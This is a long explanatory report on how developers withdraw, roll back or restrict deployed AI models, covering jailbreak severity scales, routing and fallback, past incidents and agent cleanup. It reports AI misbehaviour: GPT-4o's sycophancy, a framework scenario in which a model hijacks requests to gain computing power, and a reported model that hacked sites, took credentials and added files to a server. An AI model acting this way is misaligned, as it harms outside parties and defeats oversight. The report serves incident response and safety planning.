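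Each version a developer keeps is another set of weights to protect from theft. Safety classifiers are separate from the weights, so a thief could run the model without them. Old models are usually less valuable to steal than new ones, but a version from three months ago may be nearly as capable as its successor. A warm standby spreads the weights over many machines, whereas a developer can keep stored weights encrypted in one or two places.

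These objections apply much more strongly to keeping every version in service than to storing it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the previous version on at least partial standby for some weeks after a release and store older ones with all their parts. The developer would also need to record each version's known faults so that nobody restores a dangerous one in a hurry.

### Rehearsals

A stored version can stop working even if nobody changes it, because the software and chips around it change. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggested restarting old models occasionally for the models' own sake. The commenter expected this to need very little computing power but warned that reinstalling the necessary software might be difficult. Developers who did this would discover that difficulty before an emergency.

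A useful rehearsal starts on a machine that has never run the old version, with the caches cleared, as in the measurements by Kim and colleagues. A machine that ran the version recently may still have its compiled files and start unusually fast. Staff restore all seven parts from storage and time each step. They then check ordinary answers, safety tests, tool calls and whether the old version can read current user memory. OpenAI advises customers moving to a new model to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers, speed and cost, and the same comparison works when returning to an old model.

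After that, the operator can give the old version a small share of real traffic and increase it gradually. A post on tianpan.co describes teams that replay recent requests to the old model throughout a release, which tests it and keeps its cache full. The post warns that an automatic release system can treat a rollback as an ordinary change and put the faulty version back an hour later. A rehearsal should include turning that system off.

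A passed rehearsal shows that one complete version started on particular hardware and software, in a measured time and under a measured load. A small test can miss the main bottleneck. In the example above, the shared store can deliver one copy in 10 seconds but takes 33 minutes to deliver 200. A test run when demand is low also doesn't show that enough chips will be free when demand is high. Any later change to the serving code, the tools or the memory format makes the result out of date.

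A rehearsal also cannot rule out a defect that nobody tests for. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. If OpenAI had used the same checks that month to rehearse a return to an older GPT-4o, the older version could have passed even if it was sycophantic too.

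## Deciding whether to withdraw, and how much

A developer with a tested older version can roll back to it, but often has to decide whether to do so before anyone knows what went wrong. Withdrawal is rarely the only choice. If blocking a few accounts or one feature would stop most of the harm, the developer can keep the rest of the service running.

### From blocking one user to shutting down

O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options, which they call deployment corrections, into five groups. The table lists them from mildest to strongest. Some of the costs and weaknesses listed are from their framework, and the rest follow from how the measures work.

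| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Known abusers, or everyone outside an approved list | Little for a few bans; most of the customers for an approved list | Abusers open new accounts or break into approved ones |
| Limits on rate of use | Harm that needs volume, such as mass-produced disinformation | Slower service for heavy users | A single answer is enough to do the harm |
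| Limits on features | One kind of dangerous answer or action | Blocked harmless requests, and broken software that relied on the feature | Users disguise the request or find another route |
| Limits on purposes | Use where a failure would do most damage | The customers in those fields, plus identity checks | The developer can't see what the model is used for |
| Shutdown | All use of the hosted version | Everything customers have built on it | Copies run elsewhere, or the replacement has the same fault |

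Blocking works best when the developer knows who is causing the harm. A developer that doesn't know can limit access to an approved list of customers. Both methods depend on identifying users, which is difficult when people reach the model through another company's app. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a developer under attack considers serving only approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

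In another scenario, a company raises the number of prompts it accepts per hour, and automated agents that used to stall partway through each hour can now run continuously. Opposition forces use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. To interrupt the agents again, the company restores the old limit for everyone except a few essential customers, such as emergency services. The same limit would not stop someone who needs only one answer, such as the design of a pathogen.

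Feature limits include filtering answers, retracting fine-tuned versions and preventing the model from setting its own sub-goals. A developer can also shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, but this breaks any software that sends longer prompts. Retraining the model can be slow and may not work. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them, so a new jailbreak may bring them back.

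A developer can ban high-stakes uses within hours, but it can enforce the ban only if it knows how its customers use the model. It can also replace the general model with narrower ones trained for particular jobs, but this takes too long for most emergencies.

A shutdown can go beyond ending access if the developer also cuts power to the machines or rules out a relaunch until an independent reviewer approves it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause serious economic harm or loss of life. They set out the narrower measures to limit harm to customers who depend on a model and to make developers more willing to act as a precaution.

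Developers can combine these measures, using a quick, mild one to reduce the harm while they prepare a stronger one. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2025, when it changed the system prompt the night before it began the rollback.

### Preparation and response

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, borrowed from cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, the developer lists the ways its model could cause serious harm, chooses a trigger for each, and writes a response plan that assigns roles. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers who run safety-critical services.

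Once the model is in service, the developer monitors it by continuing to test it, scanning requests and answers, and collecting reports from users and the press. Staff sort the resulting alerts into real incidents, false alarms, and known harmless activity, such as an authorised security test.

When an incident is real, the developer alerts the relevant agencies and companies, judges how serious it is, and then tries to contain the damage and fix the cause. If someone is using the model to design a pathogen, closing the account may contain the incident. If that person has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but the developer can still prevent the model from helping anyone else. The final stage covers repair, relaunch and review.

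Companies have since put some of the 2023 framework into practice. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

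In their 2023 plan, O'Brien and colleagues mostly assume that a developer's own staff will detect the problem and choose the response. In June 2026, however, another company's researchers found the problem, and a government forced the response within a day. A response plan therefore needs a section on what to do when an outsider brings the evidence, including who can examine it and how quickly.

### Triggers and who may act

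A trigger is an observation that obliges someone to respond. For biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues suggest using as a trigger evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes the same abilities to design. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it fixed the problem.

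If the developer sets its triggers too low, staff get so many false alarms that they stop taking alerts seriously, but if it sets them too high, it misses real incidents. Attackers can also spread their activity over weeks so that no single event looks suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

Some responses have to be automatic because a person would be too slow. For example, a filter must block a pathogen design before the user receives it. People still need the power to act when no trigger has fired, since nobody can list every possible failure in advance.

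The framework's most detailed scenario combines the two. Between 1 and 2 am, about 15% of a model's answers suddenly have nothing to do with the questions. This exceeds the 3% limit on unsatisfactory answers, which automatically suspends access for all but a small group of essential customers. The security team finds that those customers are still getting strange answers, and by 5 am it concludes that someone has hacked the service. While the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking them. The team later discovers that the model itself was hijacking requests to obtain more computing power.

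The team leader could act because the company had decided beforehand who had the authority to do so. O'Brien and colleagues describe several ways other industries divide this authority, but don't recommend a particular one. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull the "Andon cord" to stop work. Amazon's customer service agents can similarly withdraw a defective product from sale. In the Covid-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, and regulators reviewed the board's recommendation on restarting.

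In all these cases, stopping is easier because it doesn't need everyone's agreement. The same approach suits AI models, as long as more senior people make the decisions that would do more harm if they were wrong. An engineer on duty could safely be allowed to restore a rate limit or switch on a stricter filter. Someone more senior should decide on a full shutdown, but the company should name deputies and set a time limit, so that the duty leader decides if nobody senior answers within, say, 20 minutes.

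### What companies promise in their safety policies

Most leading developers publish a safety policy that explains how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all but three, those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA, set conditions for halting deployment. Some of the wording has gone out of date since the comparison was made in December 2025. Anthropic, for example, has replaced the version that METR examined.

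These conditions mainly concern models that a company has not yet released. METR describes them as commitments to stop deploying a model if worrying capabilities emerge before the company has suitable protections. In the version that METR quotes, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". OpenAI did not say in that passage whether it would take down a released model, or how fast. One could still read the promise as covering released models, because keeping a model available is a form of deployment.

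The thresholds also fit the events of June 2026 poorly. They generally describe what a model can do, whereas a jailbreak is a failure of the protections around it. A company could pass every capability test before release, add the protections its policy requires, and still have to decide what to do when someone bypasses those protections.

On June 30, Anthropic promised to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" for the most severe jailbreaks immediately after confirming their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. This commits Anthropic to act quickly, but Anthropic decides when it has confirmed the severity, and a mitigation could be anything from a new filter to a full withdrawal.

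California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so vague wording may be safer for a company than a precise promise to withdraw a model.

### Acting before the cause is known

When an alarm might be false, a developer can compare the harm it expects to prevent with the cost of withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is worthwhile if

p × H × (1 − s) > C

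where p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the daily harm if it is, s is the share of that harm that would move to other models, and C is the daily cost of withdrawal.

Suppose that p is 0.1, H is $50 million and C is $3 million. If none of the harm would move elsewhere, withdrawal prevents an expected $5 million of harm a day at a cost of $3 million. If half would move, it prevents only $2.5 million, and the developer should leave the model in service. Withdrawal breaks even when s, the share of harm that moves elsewhere, is 0.4. If investigators then found that the alarm was twice as likely to be real, raising p to 0.2, withdrawal would be worthwhile even with half the harm moving elsewhere.

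The same calculation can help the developer decide how much to withdraw. Suppose the developer could turn off one feature, which would stop 80% of the harm and cost $0.5 million a day. The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost, in millions of dollars a day.

| Measure | No harm moves (s = 0) | Half moves (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 |
| Turn off the feature | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |

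Turning off the feature is better in both cases, although full withdrawal also passes the test when s is 0. If no harm moves elsewhere, withdrawing the whole model is better only if turning off the feature would stop less than half the harm.

The value of s is especially hard to estimate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of how much it would cost to make four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore get help from another model cheaply. But s measures how much of the harm moves to other models, so if those models are much less capable, s may be low even when most attackers switch. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying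 that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, it was in effect claiming that s was close to 1.

The formula also leaves out several things that can change the answer.

It assumes that harm stops when the model is withdrawn, but a stolen database or a published pathogen design goes on causing damage. H should therefore include all the later harm that one more day of service could cause. Any dollar value placed on deaths is disputable, and some harms are so large that a developer may reasonably refuse to accept even a small chance of them.

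The size of the harm is also uncertain, and using the most likely figure can mislead. Suppose that, if the alarm is real, there is a 90% chance that the harm is $5 million a day and a 10% chance that it is $455 million. The average is $50 million, as in the example. A manager who used the most likely figure, $5 million, would calculate an expected harm of only $0.5 million a day and keep the model running.

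Withdrawal also has one-off costs, such as broken software and lost trust. In the first example, where withdrawal gains $2 million a day, one-off costs of $10 million would make it worthwhile only if the investigation lasted more than five days.

The developer and its customers bear most of C, while other people may suffer most of H, so a company that counts only its own losses will withdraw models too rarely. O'Brien and colleagues note that a cautious company can also lose customers to a less cautious one, so they suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to make withdrawal less costly.

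### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Developers and governments have had no common way to estimate the harm from a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with industry partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | What it asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available tools do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
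| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models does an attack take, once the attacker knows the technique? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

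The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can't lower the provisional level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, a fix will take a long time, or attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

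A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model does not. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell at that time would have rated highly, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Ratings can also rise, because a secret technique scores zero for discoverability until someone posts it online, at which point it gets the full discoverability score.

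Capability gain plays much the same role as (1 − s) in the formula, because both measure what attackers would lose if they could not use this model. The rating therefore depends heavily on which alternatives the model is compared with. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that bypass would rate at or near the bottom of the draft's scale. An official who doubted Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would also doubt that rating, so the scale can show where the two sides disagree but can't resolve the disagreement.

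Adding the scores also means that a public technique that gives a small advantage could get the same total as a secret one that gives a very large advantage, even though a developer has days to deal with the secret one and perhaps no time to deal with the public one. Anyone deciding on a withdrawal should therefore look at the four scores separately. The draft also covers only cybersecurity, so it would not have registered GPT-4o's sycophancy, which was a fault in the model's ordinary behaviour.

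In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of its own framework. According to Kumari's *Explained*, it aims to give developers a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Like Anthropic's draft, it grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so an industry body now supports the draft's main ideas. Security teams use CVSS to decide which flaws to repair first, and a jailbreak score could serve the same purpose. A developer would still need more than a score to decide whether to add a filter or withdraw the model, because the score doesn't include the disruption to customers.

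### How much evidence is enough

Automated systems can do great damage before anyone understands the fault. O'Brien and colleagues argue for rapid intervention, citing a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Waiting for certainty can also make withdrawal more expensive, because customers build more of their work on a model the longer it is available.

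Most early alarms may be false. If a developer withdraws a model whenever p reaches 0.1, up to nine in ten withdrawals will be unnecessary. Customers will move to other companies, some with weaker safeguards, and staff will hesitate when the next alarm comes. This is a good reason to start with measures that are easy to reverse, but it is a weaker objection when the possible harm is permanent, because nine unnecessary interruptions may be acceptable if a tenth prevents a disaster.

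Withdrawing a model can also harm people who use it to defend against attacks. The security professionals who signed the open letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called it "dangerous" to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason, according to Fortune (2026). In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release with early access to Mythos Preview. He also argues that attackers have other models to use. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in three.

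Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equally dangerous, and Mythos Preview was an earlier model than the ones the government restricted. Krikorian's figures on repairs also suggest that a short withdrawal would harm defenders less than he implies. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and developers had repaired 97 of them. With so many known flaws still unrepaired, a few weeks without new discoveries might matter little, although defenders would also lose the model's help in writing repairs. Krikorian accepts that export controls can provide extra time, which may be all a developer needs to build a new filter.

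Waiting for the developer to agree that the evidence is strong would also be a mistake. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argues that AI companies have an incentive to play down the severity of outside researchers' findings. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and reports that companies have disputed even his organisation's severity ratings. Gleave stands to gain from a larger role for outside testers, but the conflict of interest he describes is real, because a company that accepts a high rating may have to withdraw its own product.

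Krikorian's strongest objection is that the government published no threshold for switching off a model and no technical finding, and offered no independent review or way to contest the order's scope. Some of these omissions are understandable, because a full review can't be done in an afternoon and publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers. But a government or company can publish its thresholds long before an emergency. It can also show the evidence to an independent tester in confidence, and set the withdrawal to expire after a few days unless someone with authority renews it.

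## Switching a hosted model off or back

To withdraw or roll back a hosted model, the operator has to change which version answers requests. Requests usually pass through a router, software that matches the name of the requested model to a server running it. An engineer can change the router's settings in seconds. Most of the work is checking that the earlier version behaves as expected and finding everything that still depends on the faulty one.

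### The procedure

Staff first stop the rollout. Developers often release a new version to a growing share of users, so the faulty model could otherwise reach more people while engineers investigate. Staff should also freeze unrelated changes, because a second change on the same day makes it hard to tell whether the rollback worked.

Staff then record the current state before the rollback overwrites it. The record should cover the snapshot behind each alias, each version's share of traffic, and the system prompt, classifiers and settings on each type of hardware. tianpan.co's *The AI Rollback Ritual*, a guide for companies that build products on AI models, recommends including the past 30 days of changes to prompts, which helps if the fault began before anyone noticed it. Staff should also save examples of bad answers so they can test the earlier version on the same questions.

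Next, they point the alias at the earlier snapshot. This redirects only requests that use the alias. Customer software that requests the faulty snapshot by its dated name will keep reaching it until the operator blocks or redirects that name too.

The guide advises running the stored test questions, sending 10% of traffic to the restored version for 30 minutes, and then moving the rest if the measurements look normal. It gives no evidence for these figures. In a service with a million requests an hour, the restored version would answer 50,000 requests in that half-hour. This is enough to detect a small change in how often a common problem occurs, but a fault that affects one answer in 100,000 would probably not appear. Meanwhile, the faulty version would answer another 450,000 requests. That may be acceptable if the faulty version is only irritating. If it is helping people attack hospitals,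 the operator should move all traffic at once, or return errors until the earlier version is ready.

The operator also has to decide what happens to requests already in progress. It can cut them off, or it can "drain" the server by sending it no new requests and letting it finish the current ones. Draining works well for chat answers, which usually take seconds or minutes. A long task could keep a withdrawn model running for hours, so draining needs a deadline.

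On June 12, 2026, Anthropic chose to cut off sessions using Fable 5, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, a summary of its announcement. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute, and found that his access ended at 9:59 pm Eastern Time. Others may have lost access slightly earlier or later.

If an operator stores finished answers to reuse for common questions, users may still receive a faulty model's answers after it has been switched off, so staff need to delete the stored answers. Cached prompts are less of a concern because another model can't use them and they soon expire. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour. A router may also keep sending a conversation to the server or model that handled it before. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its API does this for about an hour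 after a request has gone to a fallback model.

Finally, staff monitor error rates and speed to check that the service is working, and answer length and scores on test questions to spot possible changes in behaviour. They also need to monitor whichever model takes over the traffic. IsDown lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 about four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. IsDown lists no cause, and Claude models had similar problems several times that week, so the timing may be a coincidence.

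### Errors and fallback models

If there is no suitable earlier version, the operator can return an error or send requests to a fallback model. Anthropic did both on June 12. In its apps, new sessions used the customer's default model or Opus 4.8. API requests for Fable 5 returned an error message suggesting Opus 4.8.

When a model is withdrawn, a person using a chat app can read a notice and judge whether the new answers are good enough. A company may have tested its product with only one model. Returning an error lets the company choose the replacement, although its product may not work in the meantime. Automatically falling back to another model avoids that interruption but can give worse results. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project on which Fable 5 had been making good progress until it was withdrawn, and reports that Opus 4.7 and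 4.8 were much less accurate on the same work.

The fallback must also lack the fault or ability that caused the problem. Anthropic applies this principle to individual requests. When a classifier blocks a biology request to Fable 5, Opus 5 answers instead because it is less capable in biology and would be less useful to an attacker.

A fallback set up for blocked requests may not work when a model is withdrawn. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the API returns the HTTP success code, 200, and marks the response as a "refusal". After the withdrawal, it returned a 404 error. A program needs to check for both refusals and error codes to handle both cases. Anthropic's automatic fallback retries only requests that a classifier has blocked. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the original refusal, so customers need to arrange enough capacity on it beforehand.

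The operator should always tell users about a switch. In February 2026, OpenAI was sending some requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 when automated monitors detected possible cyberattack work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users at first, and its other apps were to follow within days. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a user complained that the model had become slower and felt different that afternoon. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering.

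The logs showed the substitution, but most users had no reason to check them. OpenAI has since said that Codex, its coding tool, will not silently switch models through the button that offers to retry a request on a faster model, but this promise covers only that button. OpenAI may also cut off a company's API access after suspicious activity and return an error that names its cyber policy, so the company's software can at least detect the change.

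A hidden substitution can lead a company to rely on a model it has never tested, and can mislead researchers about which model produced a result. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, therefore records the model behind each answer. When Anthropic's apps replace Fable 5 after a block, they label the answer with the name of the model that produced it. The analyst firm Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as saying that the app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation.

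A substitute model can also stay in use after the original returns. Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, moved its customers' agents and automated workflows from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during the suspension. After Fable 5 returned on July 1, those agents and workflows stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers switched them back (Cosmic, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, 2026).

A rollback through an alias can be just as hard to notice, so the operator should announce it and include the exact snapshot name in every response.

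### Why a faulty model is hard to revert

A faulty model can keep giving fluent answers at normal speed, without the crash or error message that a bad change to ordinary software often causes. People may also disagree about whether the model is faulty at all. OpenAI's October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna made answers about 12% shorter. Infobae reports that the model's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and that its score on a harder version fell from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI published these results when it released the update, so it had evidently accepted the decline. An automatic alarm could have detected the lower scores, but someone would still have had to decide whether shorter, less flattering answers justified them.

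Even when everyone agrees that the answers are worse, the weights may not be the cause. The problem could be in the software for one type of chip, in the router, or in the instructions. Restoring earlier weights would then take time without fixing it.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Among other changes, OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

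Before release, OpenAI's results on stored test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had used in training, so a flattering model would probably do well. The ratings could also mislead engineers during a rollback, because they might fall when a less flattering version returned.

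OpenAI spent two days watching early use and feedback before it acted. It says Sunday night's change to the system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but it gives no measurements. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day, so the faulty weights stayed in use for at least some users until about four days after the release was complete.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail. Users who noticed a difference had little information to trace it to a particular update. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, test for sycophancy, and block releases over behavioural problems even when metrics are good.

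### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to the systems that run the models. The table gives the dates. TPUs are Google's AI chips, which Anthropic uses alongside chips from Amazon and Nvidia.

| Fault | Effect | Began | Reverted or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
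| Routing | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | August 5 | Fix released September 4; complete on Anthropic's own platform and Google's Vertex AI by September 16, and on Amazon Bedrock by September 18 |
| TPU settings | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | August 25 | September 2 |
| TPU compiler | The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared from the choices | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates) | September 4 for Haiku 3.5; September 12 for Opus 3; no date given for Sonnet 4 |

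The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

Bedrock received the routing fix two days after the other platforms. Anthropic doesn't say exactly why, but it explains that each type of hardware needs its own optimisations and that engineers must check any change on every platform and configuration. The partner clouds needed no fix for the TPU faults, which did not affect them.

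Anthropic reverted the change behind the compiler fault model by model as evidence appeared. It first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5 and later noticed that user complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same cause. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reverted the change there as a precaution.

The compiler fault also shows how a repair can expose another fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to calculations that ran at different levels of precision and so could identify different tokens as the most likely. They rewrote the code and removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also masked a second problem, a fast method for finding likely tokens that occasionally gave completely wrong results.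 After the rollback, they switched to an exact method, which made the service slightly less efficient. The rollback ended the immediate problem, but the engineers still had to find its cause before they could safely update the code again.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until later that month. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. A dated record of all changes, not only new models, would have made the link easier to spot.

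### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all in the product around the model. Companies that used the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting too long for answers. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they preferred better answers. On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time to see the effect of each. One test showed that this instruction reduced performance by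 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

The other fault began on March 26. Anthropic wanted Claude Code to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A programming error made the software discard it on every later turn too. Claude kept editing files and using tools without a record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the error on April 10.

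### What agents leave behind

An agent is a model that carries out a long task with tools, such as a web browser or a program that edits files. AWS says Fable 5 can work on its own for several days and pass parts of a task to other agents. The model chooses the next action, but separate software usually carries it out. Switching off the model therefore stops it from choosing new actions but does not stop programs that are already running, cancel the agent's passwords, or undo its earlier actions.

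Stopping an agent partway through a task can be worse than never starting the task. For example, an agent stopped halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database might leave staff using both the old database and the new one. The operator could give the agent a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point, but if the agent itself is causing harm, staff should stop it immediately and repair the work themselves.

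Giving the task to another model has its own risks. When a classifier stops a Claude model partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model receives the text written so far but none of the reasoning or tool calls in that partial answer. Anthropic tells customers to leave unfinished tool calls out of the next request. If a customer's software has already carried out one of these calls, the new model may have no record of it and could repeat a payment or an order. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 saves. The Claude Code error suggests how much an agent's work can suffer without this history. Before another model continues, someone should compare the agent's records with what actually happened.

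Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns* reports OpenAI's disclosure that, during internal testing, its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and accessed credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity). Stopping the AI would not have made those credentials safe, because anyone with a copy could use them until their owners replaced them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI also apologised for hacking Australian government websites, where it accessed non-public data and added files to a server. Someone with access to the server has to find and delete such files, and nobody can undo the access to the data.

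| What remains | What to do | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Running programs, other agents and scheduled jobs | Stop or cancel them | Whoever runs the machines |
| Credentials the customer gave the agent | Revoke them and end any open sessions | The customer or the service that issued them |
| Credentials the agent found or created | Trace them in the logs, then revoke or replace them | The owner of each account |
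| Half-finished changes to files or databases | Complete them or restore a backup | The owner of the files or database |
| Emails, payments and orders | Correct, refund or cancel them where possible | The customer, often with the recipient's help |
| Copied data | Delete known copies and warn the people affected | Whoever holds the copies, and the data's owner |

Staff should block the agent's tools first, because this prevents further actions even if the model is still answering. They can then revoke the agent's credentials and those of any other agents it started. Some repairs require access to the accounts the agent used, so staff should have their own credentials ready before revoking the agent's. They also need to save the logs before deleting anything, or they may lose the only record of what to undo.

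A withdrawn model may also have been checking another agent's work. OpenAI advises developers to make their software "fail closed" when a review is unavailable, which means blocking the action until someone can review it. Without this precaution, switching off the reviewer could let the other agent act unchecked.

Customers should also cancel tasks that are waiting to be retried. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly nineteen days, and a program that kept retrying could have resumed an old task with outdated instructions and data when access returned.

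## Partner clouds, private installations and dependent customers

A developer can follow this procedure only on machines it controls. Many companies buy access to a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where they already have accounts, security checks and spending commitments.

### Who runs each copy

Anthropic divides the cloud versions of Claude into those it operates and those its partners operate. The table shows how this affects a withdrawal.

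| Route to Claude | Who runs the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, usually at Anthropic's request |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google, usually at Anthropic's request |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
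| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines | Anthropic, or Microsoft by cutting off the machines |

Bedrock separates the developer from its model most strictly. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps an account for each model provider in every Region (a group of data centres) where Bedrock is available. AWS copies the provider's software into these accounts, which the provider can't access. This keeps customers' prompts private from Anthropic, but it also means Anthropic can't log in and switch a model off.

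AWS then has to close every route to the model, or some software could keep getting answers. Fable 5 has three names on Bedrock: one for requests that stay in a single Region, one for requests AWS may route within the United States, and one for requests it may send anywhere. Customers in 33 Regions can use at least one of these names, through two types of web address. In June 2026, AWS announced the removal of Fable 5 about half an hour before Willison lost access on Anthropic's own service. A cooperative partner therefore needn't add much delay, although the announcement doesn't show when AWS finished removing the model.

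Microsoft Foundry gives the developer more control. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic operates the model in both versions of the service. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that in the version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft owns the machines that receive and answer requests. Some customers dislike this because Anthropic still processes their data. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude to be used through Foundry. A bank that uses Bedrock instead is more separate from Anthropic, but Anthropic then needs AWS's help to withdraw a model.

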